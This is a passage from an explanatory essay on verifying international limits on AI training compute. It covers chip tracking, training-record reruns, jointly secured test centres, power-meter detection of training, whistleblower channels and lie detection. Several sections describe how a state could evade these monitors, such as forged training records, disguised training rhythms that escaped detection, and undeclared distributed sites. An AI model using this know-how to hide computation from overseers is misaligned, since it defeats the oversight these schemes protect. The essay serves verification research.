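After a chip is installed, somebody has to check that it stays where it is. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways of doing this:

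- Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and put up cameras to show whether anyone removes them. Governments could begin this at once, but they would have to let foreigners in.
- The chip reports its own location. It answers messages from servers around the world, and the servers time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. An outsider learns only the chip's approximate position.

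The second method depends on a secret key stored in the chip, which proves that the reply came from that chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere it is not. Scher and Thiergart think that today's chips probably need better protection against tampering before a rival state could rely on this method. Even if a chip is secure, it may stop replying because it is broken, switched off or in the wrong place, and inspectors would have to find out which.

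A system of this kind would need to know about every chip factory, including those in China. Huawei became the leading source of AI computing power in China during 2025, at least officially, after official Nvidia exports paused. The United States would therefore want inspectors in the plants that make Huawei's chips, and China would want proof that TSMC and Nvidia were not secretly supplying American agencies. Chip factories contain valuable trade secrets, so both requests would meet the objection Khrushchev raised to on-site inspections of seismic events, that inspectors could use them to spy.

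### Chips that escape the count

The count would resemble the uranium balance in South Africa:

chips made = chips in declared data centres + chips proven destroyed + chips missing

Any error on the left or in the first two terms on the right shows up as missing chips. For instance, Epoch's sales figures do not subtract chips that owners have retired. This hardly affects Epoch's total, because most of the chips are recent, but verifying a treaty would require evidence of what happened to the retired ones. If inspectors could account for 99% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 200,000 or so would be enough for 200 sites like the one in the 29-day example.

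Chips sold before a treaty takes effect are probably the biggest problem, because tracking from the factory covers only new chips and millions would already be in use. States would have to declare the existing ones, and their rivals would have to search for any they left out. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this search would be needed only once, when the treaty began, if tracking worked perfectly afterwards. Old chips also become less useful as they wear out and better ones appear. But a 2025 chip can still do forbidden work in 2028, and the hidden stock would be largest in the treaty's first years, when the parties had least reason to trust each other.

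Smuggling shows how easily new chips can go missing. Epoch AI cites an outside estimate that smugglers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024, in breach of American export controls, though the number is very uncertain. According to press reports, they smuggled at least tens of thousands of chips in 2025. Epoch considers this too small to close much of the gap between China and the big American companies. That is true of commercial competition, where millions of chips matter, but a treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be hard to enforce if inspectors lost track of 1,000.

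A treaty might prevent chip smuggling better than export controls do, since China would have agreed to help enforce it and every chip would have a registered location. But it might also do worse, because smugglers have so far worked against the American government, whereas a state that broke the treaty could order its own customs officers to ignore the smuggling.

Researchers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites with less data passing between them. Ten buildings with 1,000 H100s each could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days if the distance between them caused no loss of efficiency, or in 58 days if it halved their efficiency. None of the ten would stand out in a satellite image. As algorithms improve, a limit on training compute would also have to fall to cover the same dangers.

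Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail as limits fall. They do not recommend putting most of the research effort there, since progress may be easier on tracking new chips and monitoring known ones. Insiders may reveal some of the sites that satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart conclude that, because training can be distributed across sites, inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small declared data centres, any of which could be doing part of a forbidden training run.

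## Checking what a known data centre computes

Suppose State A has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100s and inspectors have counted every chip. They know how much work the site could do, but not what it has done. Baker and colleagues split their two tasks, checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work, into four questions:

1. Has the state described its declared work truthfully?
2. Does that work meet the rule?
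3. Do the declared jobs account for everything the known chips did?
4. Does the state have other chips that it has not declared?

Satellite searches and chip tracking address the fourth question, and the first three concern sites that everyone knows about. A state that wants to cheat will pick the question the verifier answers worst, so the chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four. A verifier who would catch 90% of cheats on each of the first three questions but only 5% of hidden sites will catch about 5% of well-informed cheats. (A state could also spread small violations across several questions, which this rule of thumb ignores.)

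### Snapshots, records and reruns

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to answer the first question without making a developer hand over its models. (Chinchilla was a language model from 2022.) The scheme adapts a method that other researchers had devised for proving who trained a model. It works like this:

1. Each chip runs firmware, the basic software that controls it, which copies the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. The owner keeps this snapshot. The chip also calculates a *hash*, a short string of digits that would change if anyone altered even one number in the snapshot, and stores it where the owner cannot rewrite it.
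2. The developer keeps a training record. This contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the model saved at intervals. At first the developer gives the verifier only hashes of the record, which reveal nothing about its contents.
3. The verifier picks chips at random from a register of everything the state owns. An inspector visits them, or the state removes any sensitive storage and ships them to a neutral site. The inspector checks each serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
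4. For every hash, the developer has to identify a training record that leads to that snapshot.
5. On computers that both sides trust, the verifier chooses a few short stretches of the record and repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each. The result should nearly match the next saved copy. It will not match exactly, because small hardware differences build up.
6. If the stretches match, programs on the same computers check the record against the rule, for example by adding up the operations or searching the data for banned material.

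Rerunning a whole training run would cost as much as the original. Sampling is far cheaper, and a small example shows how well it can work. Say that a treaty limits training to 10²⁵ FLOP, and that a state with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model to twice that limit. Snapshots from the first half prove nothing, because the state could have stopped there. If the second half lasts 30 days, it needs at least 3,858 chips running at full speed. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will save at least one during that half. About 3.7% of the state's chips therefore hold incriminating evidence, and the chance that *s* random inspections find at least one of them is

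1 − (1 − 0.037)ˢ

Ten inspections give a 31% chance, 62 give 90% and 120 give 99%.

Smaller training runs use fewer chips, so catching them takes many more inspections. For a stock of 100,000 H100s and a 90% chance of detection, Shavit calculates that a verifier would have to inspect 60 chips a year to catch a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 771 to catch one of about 10²⁵. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require inspecting 24,300 chips a year. The same formula gives about 7,600 chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest limit in the treaty proposals.

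Shavit also estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming a global stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The assumed stock equals 30 million H100s, more than the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in late 2025, so the estimate is not badly out of date.

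These figures assume that the register is complete, that the firmware works as intended and that the verifier can recognise a false record. The last assumption is the weakest. If a state has falsified 5% of the stretches in a record, rerunning 45 random stretches gives a 90% chance of picking at least one false one. But if the test recognises only half of the false stretches it examines, the chance of catching the state falls to 68%. Researchers have forged records that passed the original version of the test, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed better tests for forgeries among the research that verification needs.

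The verifier has one advantage because the developer must commit to a record before it knows which tests the verifier will run. The verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods.

Rivals also use different chips. A verifier who wanted to repeat a training run from a Huawei cluster would ideally use Huawei chips, but might suspect them of containing hidden functions that spoil the test. Baker and colleagues interviewed an expert who said that simulating the chips in software would cost around 10,000 times as much as running them. They suggest having the developer convert its code to run on the verifier's chips, then checking that the two sets of results roughly agree.

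The verifier can use the same approach to check how a state uses a finished model, by rerunning a random sample of requests and seeing whether the declared model gives the recorded answers. For a rule that requires tests before deployment, this check matters more than the training record, because it shows whether the model in use is the one that passed.

### A building that both sides control

Reruns need computers that neither side can rig. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre, possibly on neutral ground, that would provide these computers and run confidential checks on material from other sites. Baker and colleagues explain how two governments that distrust each other could jointly secure such a centre.

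State B supplies the chips and guards them, so that State A cannot alter the test. State A controls the outer room and everything that leaves it. Its guards block radio signals and outside cables, search B's staff for storage devices and watch what appears on the screens. A then brings in its model and training record, and the machines check that these match the hashes A reported earlier. After the test, only the agreed result leaves the room, and it may be just "pass" or "fail".

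This arrangement could also show whether the work meets the rule. Once the verifier has the true model inside the building, it can test whether the model helps people make biological weapons or break into networks. The two sides would still have to agree on who sees the test questions. A could prepare its model to pass if it saw them beforehand, but if it doesn't see them, it may worry that B has written questions designed to extract secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest software that enforces limits on the questions, such as allowing B to run the model but not to read its parameters.

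B would learn very little from one pass-or-fail result, but separate results for a thousand well-chosen questions could show B which kinds of network A's model can break into. So A would probably insist on a single result for the whole test, although that would make a failure harder to investigate.

Harack and colleagues are optimistic about verifying data-centre rules, but they assume five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that states can spread training across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty covers some of that work. Their conclusion is encouraging, but it is a judgement about designs that nobody has built.

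### Accounting for every chip-hour

A state could describe all its declared jobs truthfully and still leave one out. *Compute accounting* means checking that the declared uses of a data centre add up to all the work its chips could have done:

chip-hours available = chip-hours of declared work + confirmed idle time + chip-hours missing

A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its declared jobs and idle time add up to 6.8 million, 400,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for. That is less than 6% of the total, but at 40% of peak speed it is enough for about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly six times the limit that MIRI's draft treaty sets on further training of an existing model.

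The verifier must also check that the declared jobs needed as many hours as the state claims. Baker and colleagues describe three warning signs of undeclared work: the declared work seems unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than it requires, or their power use and heat don't follow the expected pattern.

| | What it records | What the other state must trust | What the host state must trust | Readiness |
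|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Which software ran, with which model and data | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and its protection against its own owner | Whoever approves the chip's software | On sale in some form, but probably not secure against a determined state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The maker of the tap and the seals around it | That the tap records only what the states agreed | Design and analysis still open problems in July 2025 |
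| Power meters and other sensors | Electricity use, heat, electromagnetic signals | The maker of the sensor and the seals around it | The same, though a simple meter learns much less | Meters exist, but the 2026 studies of hidden work used single chips and simulations |

On-chip features give the most direct view of what a data centre computes. *Secure boot* lets a chip run only approved system software, which could log what the chip does. *Confidential computing* lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and get a signed result without revealing the data. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of this technology, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic to test models confidentially.

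A rival government has good reason to doubt these features. The owner of a chip has unlimited private access to it, and the company that made it may answer to the owner's government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's products of this kind in 2024. Flaws in the silicon usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

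The position had not improved much by late 2026. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a preprint from November, note that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's own counters do not yet exist. (Mauricio Baker also led the RAND study with the four questions.)

Network taps and sensors are separate from the chips they monitor, so engineers can design them for security and fit them to existing chips. Both states could inspect one simple open design, take random samples apart and physically limit what the devices can transmit. A tap captures the data that chips exchange during a large job, and the verifier compares this with the traffic the declared job should produce. To capture all of it, engineers would have to redesign equipment next to the chip or in the same package. Taps further away are easier to install but capture less. Encrypted traffic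 is useless to the verifier unless the host shares the key.

Sensors are simpler, but the verifier has to infer the computation from physical effects. A large system would still need millions of sensors, or one per rack if the states accept wider margins of error.

### How much work a power meter can miss

Every operation uses some energy, but the amount varies too widely for electricity use alone to show how much work a chip has done. On Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on how precisely the chip stores its numbers.

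They asked how much hidden work could escape notice if the verifier saw only the total energy and knew which number format the declared work used. They measured the energy cost of declared work under many conditions, the cost of adding more work to a fixed ten-second period, and the power an idle chip draws. Two limits then apply:

hidden work ≤ unexplained energy ÷ energy per hidden operation

hidden work ≤ time left over × the chip's top speed

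The smaller of these is the upper limit on hidden work on the chip. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. An operation in the declared format can legitimately use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the verifier has to allow for the higher figure. The verifier therefore cannot tell whether the difference, 1.09 picojoules per declared operation, went to declared or hidden work. At 0.51 picojoules per hidden operation, that energy could power hidden work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 = 0.90 times the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about idle power adds another 0.26, for a total of 1.16.

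The meter cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip works faster in some other formats. This is an upper bound that assumes several worst cases at once, and it may be impossible to reach. In an actual test, the team hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while keeping total energy within the range for honest work.

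Further information lowers the bound a good deal:

| What the verifier knows or can assume | Hidden work it cannot exclude, as a multiple of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from a rerun, and the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also that any hidden work resembles two AI workloads the team measured | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was in use and warm throughout | 0.059 |

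The bottom row depends on every condition above it, and at least one of them cannot be met yet. The team says nobody can yet observe a chip's clock speed in a way that a verifier could rely on. Without that observation, a rerun lowers the bound only to about 1. All four rows also assume that the declared work ran. The power meter cannot confirm this, so someone must check it by another method.

Even 0.059 might be too much for a strict treaty. If that figure applied to a site with 10,000 H100s, which nobody has shown, the unexcluded work over 30 days would come to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the lowest proposed limit on training. The real figure could well be higher, because the team read the energy from a counter on the chip. An outside meter would also pick up cooling and power-conversion losses, which add more uncertainty. Three other A100s gave results within 2–3% of the first,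 so the measurements look sound for that model of chip.

### Recognising the rhythm of training

A month earlier, the same three researchers had reached a more hopeful result in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). They asked whether a power meter could reveal training at a site that claimed to be only running models. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls at the same rate. User requests arrive at irregular times and don't produce this regular pattern.

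The rhythm of a real training run drifts, because one slow chip delays all the others. The team therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a faint, slowly changing tone through noise. They tested it on simulated power readings from a data centre with one dominant job and several small ones. When the operator did not try to hide the run, the method recognised it in at least 96% of five-minute periods, and it raised false alarms in 1% of periods without one. The meter only has to take two readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second.

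There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate in each would mean about three false alarms a day at every honest site. The researchers combined the evidence over time, which cut the rate to roughly 0.1% for a whole day.

Most of the eight tested ways of disguising the training barely affected detection. The most effective one hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test still detected 87% of such runs within a day. Nearly all of the other 13% would have escaped the same test however long the monitoring continued.

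Training disguised this well needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more after the team tuned the settings to suit it. These figures come from a model with only 30 million parameters, so they may be quite different for a large one. Kimpson and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from real hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp found that other ways of disguising training on a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, reduced its speed by between 28% and 69%.

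A day without an alarm from the power meter would be fairly strong evidence that A is not training at a declared site. Suppose B starts out 70% confident of this and assumes that A would use the most effective disguise if it were training. A day without an alarm then raises B's confidence to 0.7 × 0.999 / (0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.13), or 95%. This calculation relies on the simulation matching a real data centre, and nobody has yet tested the method on one. The researchers also modelled the power use of ordinary requests without real measurements to check the model against.

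An alarm is harder to interpret than the absence of one, because the method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself. Some legitimate work, such as running large batches of model tests, has a similar cycle. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation of an ambiguous finding, then conducting a focused investigation, and demanding a temporary halt only if doubts remain.

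The two power studies reached different conclusions about how much a meter reveals because they measured different things. The November study used total energy to estimate how many operations could have been run, and found that a meter reveals little. The October study ignored the total and used patterns in second-to-second power changes to detect training, which worked well. A meter can therefore show that training is happening without showing how much.

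Which result matters more depends on the rule. If a site may not train at all, the rhythm is enough to justify suspicion. If it may train models below 10²⁵ FLOP, an alarm could come from permitted training, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the size of the run runs into the energy problem again. Neither result helps much with an untested model that soldiers are already using, because it would look like any other model answering requests.

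### When the permitted work is secret too

A company wants to protect its models and data, but it can usually admit that it is training a language model. The host of a military site may also want to hide what kind of work it does and when, and how many chips it has. Every method so far requires some of this information.

The physical inspections are probably the easiest part to adapt. Inspectors do not have to enter the building if soldiers bring the selected chips out to them. For sites with no outside connection, Shavit suggests that each chip store its hashes internally until an inspector reads them. But the verifier needs a list of chips to pick from at random, and that list would reveal how many A's armed forces own. A could avoid revealing when each site is busy by reporting only the total chip-hours for all its military and civilian sites, although this would make a discrepancy harder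 to trace.

Reruns require more trust. State A would have to take a classified model, perhaps trained on intercepted messages, into a building where B owns the chips, and rely on its guards and the agreed software to ensure that only a result leaves. Harack and colleagues designed their proposal with such secrets in mind and recommend keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible. That would help with a large training cluster, which can be almost anywhere, but not with a laboratory that develops cyberweapons, because the laboratory is itself the sensitive site.

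An armed force will probably ask to exempt some chips instead. Shavit's scheme sets a civilian precedent by exempting some chips because the firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. A defence ministry could make a similar case for weapons simulations. If A has 100,000 H100s and exempts 5% of them, it could run any work it wanted to hide on those 5,000 chips, which can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days at 40% of peak speed.

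Chips that block forbidden work would remove the need to describe the permitted work in detail. Baker and colleagues discuss designs in which a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a digital licence. A's military would not want B to be able to withhold that licence in a war. In a milder version, A issues its own licences and B monitors how many, so B can see the activity but not stop it.

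These methods reveal little about a laboratory that adapts a borrowed model on a few racks of servers. Shavit's scheme does not cover small amounts of further training, and a job that size would fall within a power meter's margin of error. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features and network taps might eventually extend to small-scale use, because they record the work itself. But B could rely on them only if they were in the laboratory's own machines, which A would first have to declare.

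## Whistleblowers, interviews and the odds of keeping an AI project secret

State B cannot put a power meter in a laboratory that State A has never declared, but the people who work there know what it does. Outsiders learned most of what they know about the Soviet germ programme from senior scientists who defected. Baker and colleagues base three of their six layers of verification on insiders: whistleblower programmes, in which staff report violations deliberately; interviews, in which staff may reveal violations by accident; and national intelligence work, which includes recruiting spies. These need little new technology, so states could start using them sooner than layers that depend on secure chips.

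Insiders can also expose attempts to defeat monitoring devices. One expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally takes several layers of approval, so many people at the manufacturer would know. Another estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers. A state that wanted to sabotage the devices would probably need people with these skills, and a verifier could offer most of them a confidential way to report the sabotage.

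### A room near the office

Whistleblower schemes usually serve the informant's own government. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the fines their tips help produce, and it awarded about $600 million for 2023. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led effort to build human-level AI, includes protected channels for dissent and emergencies. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to legislate on whistleblower protections as companies automate their research. Such measures would help A's own overseers but not B, because the United States and China both treat telling a foreign government about a classified programme as a serious crime.

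An agreement would therefore have to make some disclosures to the other side legal. The physicist Joseph Rotblat suggested something similar for nuclear disarmament, with national laws that would make reporting violations to an international body every citizen's right and duty. The version that Baker and colleagues propose for AI is narrower and keeps the reports out of the public eye:

1. A and B agree which violations staff may report and how much they may say. They may not hand over models, data or code.
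2. A regularly sends relevant staff to a nearby building that B has secured. Encrypted messages might not be safe, because A could film its staff at work or tamper with their computers.
3. Every visit lasts the same time, so a long conversation does not identify the informant.
4. Employees read what A has declared about their own work, on a screen that neither government's representatives can see. They can then tell B if it is wrong.

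The last step helps people who do not know they have witnessed a violation. For example, an engineer may know that a job ran for twelve weeks but not that A declared six weeks.

A would choose whom to send to the interviews. B could check their names against published research and ask questions that a person in that job should be able to answer. Any impostors A sent would know about the deception and could report it. But some suppliers, such as the chip maker TSMC, have around 100,000 employees, so B could interview only some of them. A would also be entitled to ask its staff whether B had pressed them for trade secrets, and A's security service could use that conversation to intimidate them.

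State A would not send anyone from a laboratory it was hiding to be interviewed. State B would have a better chance of learning about the project from people outside its core staff, such as builders, maintenance workers, chip suppliers and the accountants who handled the purchases. A hidden data centre needs many such people, but State A's small laboratory needs hardly any.

Interviews could use the same building and an agreed list of questions, but they do not depend on anyone wanting to help. B would question people separately about the same project and look for contradictions, much as inspectors in South Africa compared staff accounts with surviving documents. A could rehearse the main story with its staff, but they might still contradict each other on an unrehearsed detail, such as who was on duty when a cluster failed.

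A might also object to B's officials asking the questions. Baker and colleagues note that a third party would be easier to trust with secrets but would lack a major power's intelligence capabilities. They suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries as interviewers.

### What a source risks

Baker and colleagues suggest encouraging whistleblowers with anonymity, money and asylum. Money may attract invented stories, so they suggest paying only for allegations that someone else can confirm. Asylum can attract invented stories too. An Iraqi asylum seeker known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile germ-weapons laboratories, and American officials used his account to argue for war in 2003. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

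Asylum protects a source who gets out, but not the relatives who stay behind, and the proposal does not deal with them. The UN Security Council tried to in November 2002, when Resolution 1441 allowed inspectors to interview Iraqis without officials present and to take them and their families abroad. On 7 March 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, reported that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted on the team's terms. He said it was difficult to rule out pressure on witnesses inside Iraq and that he would soon request interviews abroad, but the war began before any took place.

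Even with more time, offering to move families would have been awkward. The inspectors would have had to decide whether the offer covered parents, siblings and cousins, and an invitation could itself mark someone as an informant. An AI agreement could reduce this risk if everyone in certain jobs routinely spent time abroad with their family and met the verifier there. B could also wait to act on a tip until it had other evidence to cite, such as a satellite image. This would protect the source, but the violation could continue for longer.

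Mahdi Obeidi's case shows how strong the fear can be. He had run Iraq's centrifuge programme, and in the early 1990s he buried its key documents and some components in his garden. He met inspectors over the following years but told nobody outside Iraq about the cache until American troops had taken Baghdad. He later said he had feared for his family.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without the consent of the state being monitored, and they have often alerted the IAEA to violations. Baker and colleagues prefer to leave spying to states, because an international agency that could spy would expose its members to new risks. A country with a weak intelligence service might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, though it could not easily check their accusations.

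Recruited spies take the greatest risks. The New York Times reported in 2017, citing former American officials, that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make human sources more important, because it will spread disinformation and may weaken the security of electronic communications. The article also says that counterintelligence services could adapt crime-prediction software to work out where CIA officers will operate. That may make the officers' sources easier to catch.

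### Five hundred insiders, or twenty

Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three methods as unclear. It depends on how many accomplices a violation needs, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The historical record is of little help because it leaves out the secrets that everyone kept.

A simple model shows which of these unknowns matter. If each of *n* insiders has the same chance *p* of revealing the project in a given year, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one does so is

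1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Insiders | One year, *p* = 0.2% | Five years, *p* = 0.2% | One year, *p* = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 63% | 99% | 10% |
| 100 | 18% | 63% | 2% |
| 20 | 4% | 18% | 0.4% |

The larger numbers of insiders are realistic for a big project built in the open. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. The models are now old, and a secret project would try to use fewer people.

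The rate is much harder to estimate. The physicist David Grimes tried in 2016, using three exposed scandals, including the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. His lowest figure was about four in a million per person per year, which would give 500 insiders only a 0.2% chance of exposure in a year. That figure is probably too low, because he counted many employees who may have known nothing. But using only exposed scandals pushes the estimate up.

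The Manhattan Project had the same ambiguity about who counted as an insider. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, so a rate of 0.2% would have produced over 200 disclosures a year. Historians have identified only a small number of Soviet sources inside it. Most workers had little to reveal because they did not know they were helping to build a bomb. But the few Soviet sources gave Moscow detailed design information while the American public still did not know about the project. An AI project could likewise be exposed to one government and stay secret from everyone else.

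Insiders probably don't decide independently whether to talk, because they work under the same guards, rules and threats. Suppose that half of secret projects are tightly run, with each insider having a 0.02% chance of exposing the project in a year, and half are loosely run, with a 0.38% chance. The average is still 0.2%, but the chance that a 500-person project is exposed within a year falls from 63% to 47%. A state that meant to cheat would also choose the tighter arrangement. It could pick people with strong loyalties or vulnerable relatives, tell each of them as little as possible and punish the first person who talked while the others watched. Occasionally, one disclosure might instead encourage others.

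These numbers also determine how much B can learn from a year without a disclosure. If B starts 70% confident that A is complying, and each insider in a secret project would have a 0.2% chance of disclosing it that year, B's confidence rises to 86% if the project would have had 500 insiders, but only to 71% if it would have had 20.

### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research could shrink a project's staff. In the model, replacing 400 of 500 insiders with them cuts the yearly chance of exposure from 63% to 18%. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the remaining people would also find it harder to talk. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves very quickly because AI is doing the research.) The essay is about companies, but a state could use the same methods more easily.

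The essay describes a hypothetical researcher on a secret North Korean project who cannot leave the site, takes frequent polygraph tests and suspects that the news from other teams is false. Conditions like these are expensive to impose and make people less productive. An AI worker can't leave the building, and its operators can record everything it does and erase its memory. The leadership could therefore run a large project with a few trusted scientists, and use other AI systems to watch them and identify likely whistleblowers. The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is plausible but somewhat unlikely, partly because the data centres and their power supply would be hard to hide.

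Baker and colleagues agree that automation would weaken verification that relies on staff, but they do not expect it to remove every witness, because someone would still have to lead the project and build and maintain the data centre. They also raise the possibility of requiring AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. A state could remove that behaviour from its models, but the people who removed it would also be potential whistleblowers.

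A whistleblower also has to be believed, and according to the essay, the public might dismiss a claim that an AI can greatly speed up research as more industry hype. Readers who replied to the essay suggested that whistleblowers would need logs, internal messages or examples of the system's work. One pointed out that a developer could spread false leaks in advance so that nobody would believe a true one. But under Baker and colleagues' scheme, staff are told not to hand over secrets, which include this kind of evidence. B would have to use the tip to decide where to look, and then find its own evidence.

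### The secret project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes a much larger secret project. The research group, which includes Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, presents the scenario as a recommendation, which it calls Plan A, and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to slow AI development. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can audit. The scenario assumes that American leaders make good decisions while other governments follow their usual interests, which include cheating when that benefits them.

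The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal. It estimates that, if both governments act competently, China could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project later.

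One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller secret project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of the world's stock is used for AI research, so the open projects have roughly 200 times as much computing power for research as the secret one. The scenario predicts that the secret project would fall far behind, on the view that computing power largely determines the speed of progress. It also rates detection of a project this size as very likely even without new technology, though with less confidence.

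*Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, puts the hidden share of compute at 1.5% and says it would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. A summary by Rodriguez and Cox says that about 99% of relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Both describe the same plan, so their agreement does not confirm the estimate.

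The scenario's test is also more forgiving than a treaty's. The test is whether cheating would let China overtake everyone else, but a project can be far too slow to do that and still break the rules. At 40% of peak speed, 500,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 83 minutes and 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the proposed training limits, in 58 days.

Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, acknowledges in *Plan A*, a post published the day after it, that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. He thinks more work could improve the analysis considerably. The 80% interval does not account for the possibility that the model's main assumptions are wrong, including the assumption that the United States carries out the plan well. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls the measures against cheating "pretty far-out"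 and compares the sudden emergence of responsible leadership to a fairy tale.

Another published criticism is that people with interests of their own still have to judge the evidence, such as whether a gap in the chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. In some of the scenario's failure cases, the monitoring works but regulators defer to companies or leaders explain the warning away. The plan relies on incentives to prevent cheating, since each side would place its newest computers where the other could destroy them. That may deter a deliberate breach, but it gives nobody a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence honestly.

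This criticism applies especially to human sources. A president who has staked a career on the agreement has a motive to dismiss a defector's claims, and a rival who wants to leave it has a motive to accept them. States could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand what would count as confirmation, and by having several analysts judge a report without knowing which conclusion their government wanted. They would still face cases like Curveball's, in which officials wanted the story to be true and could not easily check it.

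### Lie detection

In the scenario, the two governments are very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists, partly because they have better lie detectors. Present methods of detecting lies are poor. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of more than 200 studies and found that people without special aids correctly distinguished lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

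The polygraph, which records signs of stress such as pulse and sweating, does better than guessing but makes too many mistakes for screening. In 2003 the US National Research Council imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. Even on a generous assumption about accuracy, a test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag 1,598 innocent people. Set to flag fewer people, it would wrongly flag only about 39 but miss eight spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

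Newer methods are still vulnerable to people who try to beat the test. In a small brain-scanning experiment in 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues identified every liar at first, but only a third after volunteers learned to make tiny finger and toe movements. In a 2024 study, Alicia von Schenk and colleagues trained a language model that correctly judged whether written statements were true about two-thirds of the time. Neither study resembles an interview with a weapons scientist whose government has prepared the answers.

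Interviewing many people could in principle make up for a weak test. At the council's first setting, the polygraph would flag about 16 of 20 liars but about three of 20 honest staff, so B could easily tell a group of liars from an honest group. But this again assumes that the errors are independent. A could train all 20 in the same countermeasures, or send only people who had already passed its own tests. It could also tell staff so little that they would believe the false story they repeated.

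Baker and colleagues mention that more reliable lie detection would strengthen interviews, but they do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. A's security service would probably use it before B's inspectors did, to find anyone on its own staff who was thinking of talking. The US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI were already giving employees polygraph tests in 2025 to trace leaks to the press. If A could question everyone who came back from B's interview room and reliably detect lies, the anonymity of the visits would give them very little protection, and fewer people would dare to report anything there.

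## A draft treaty, and the research that chip rules do not reach

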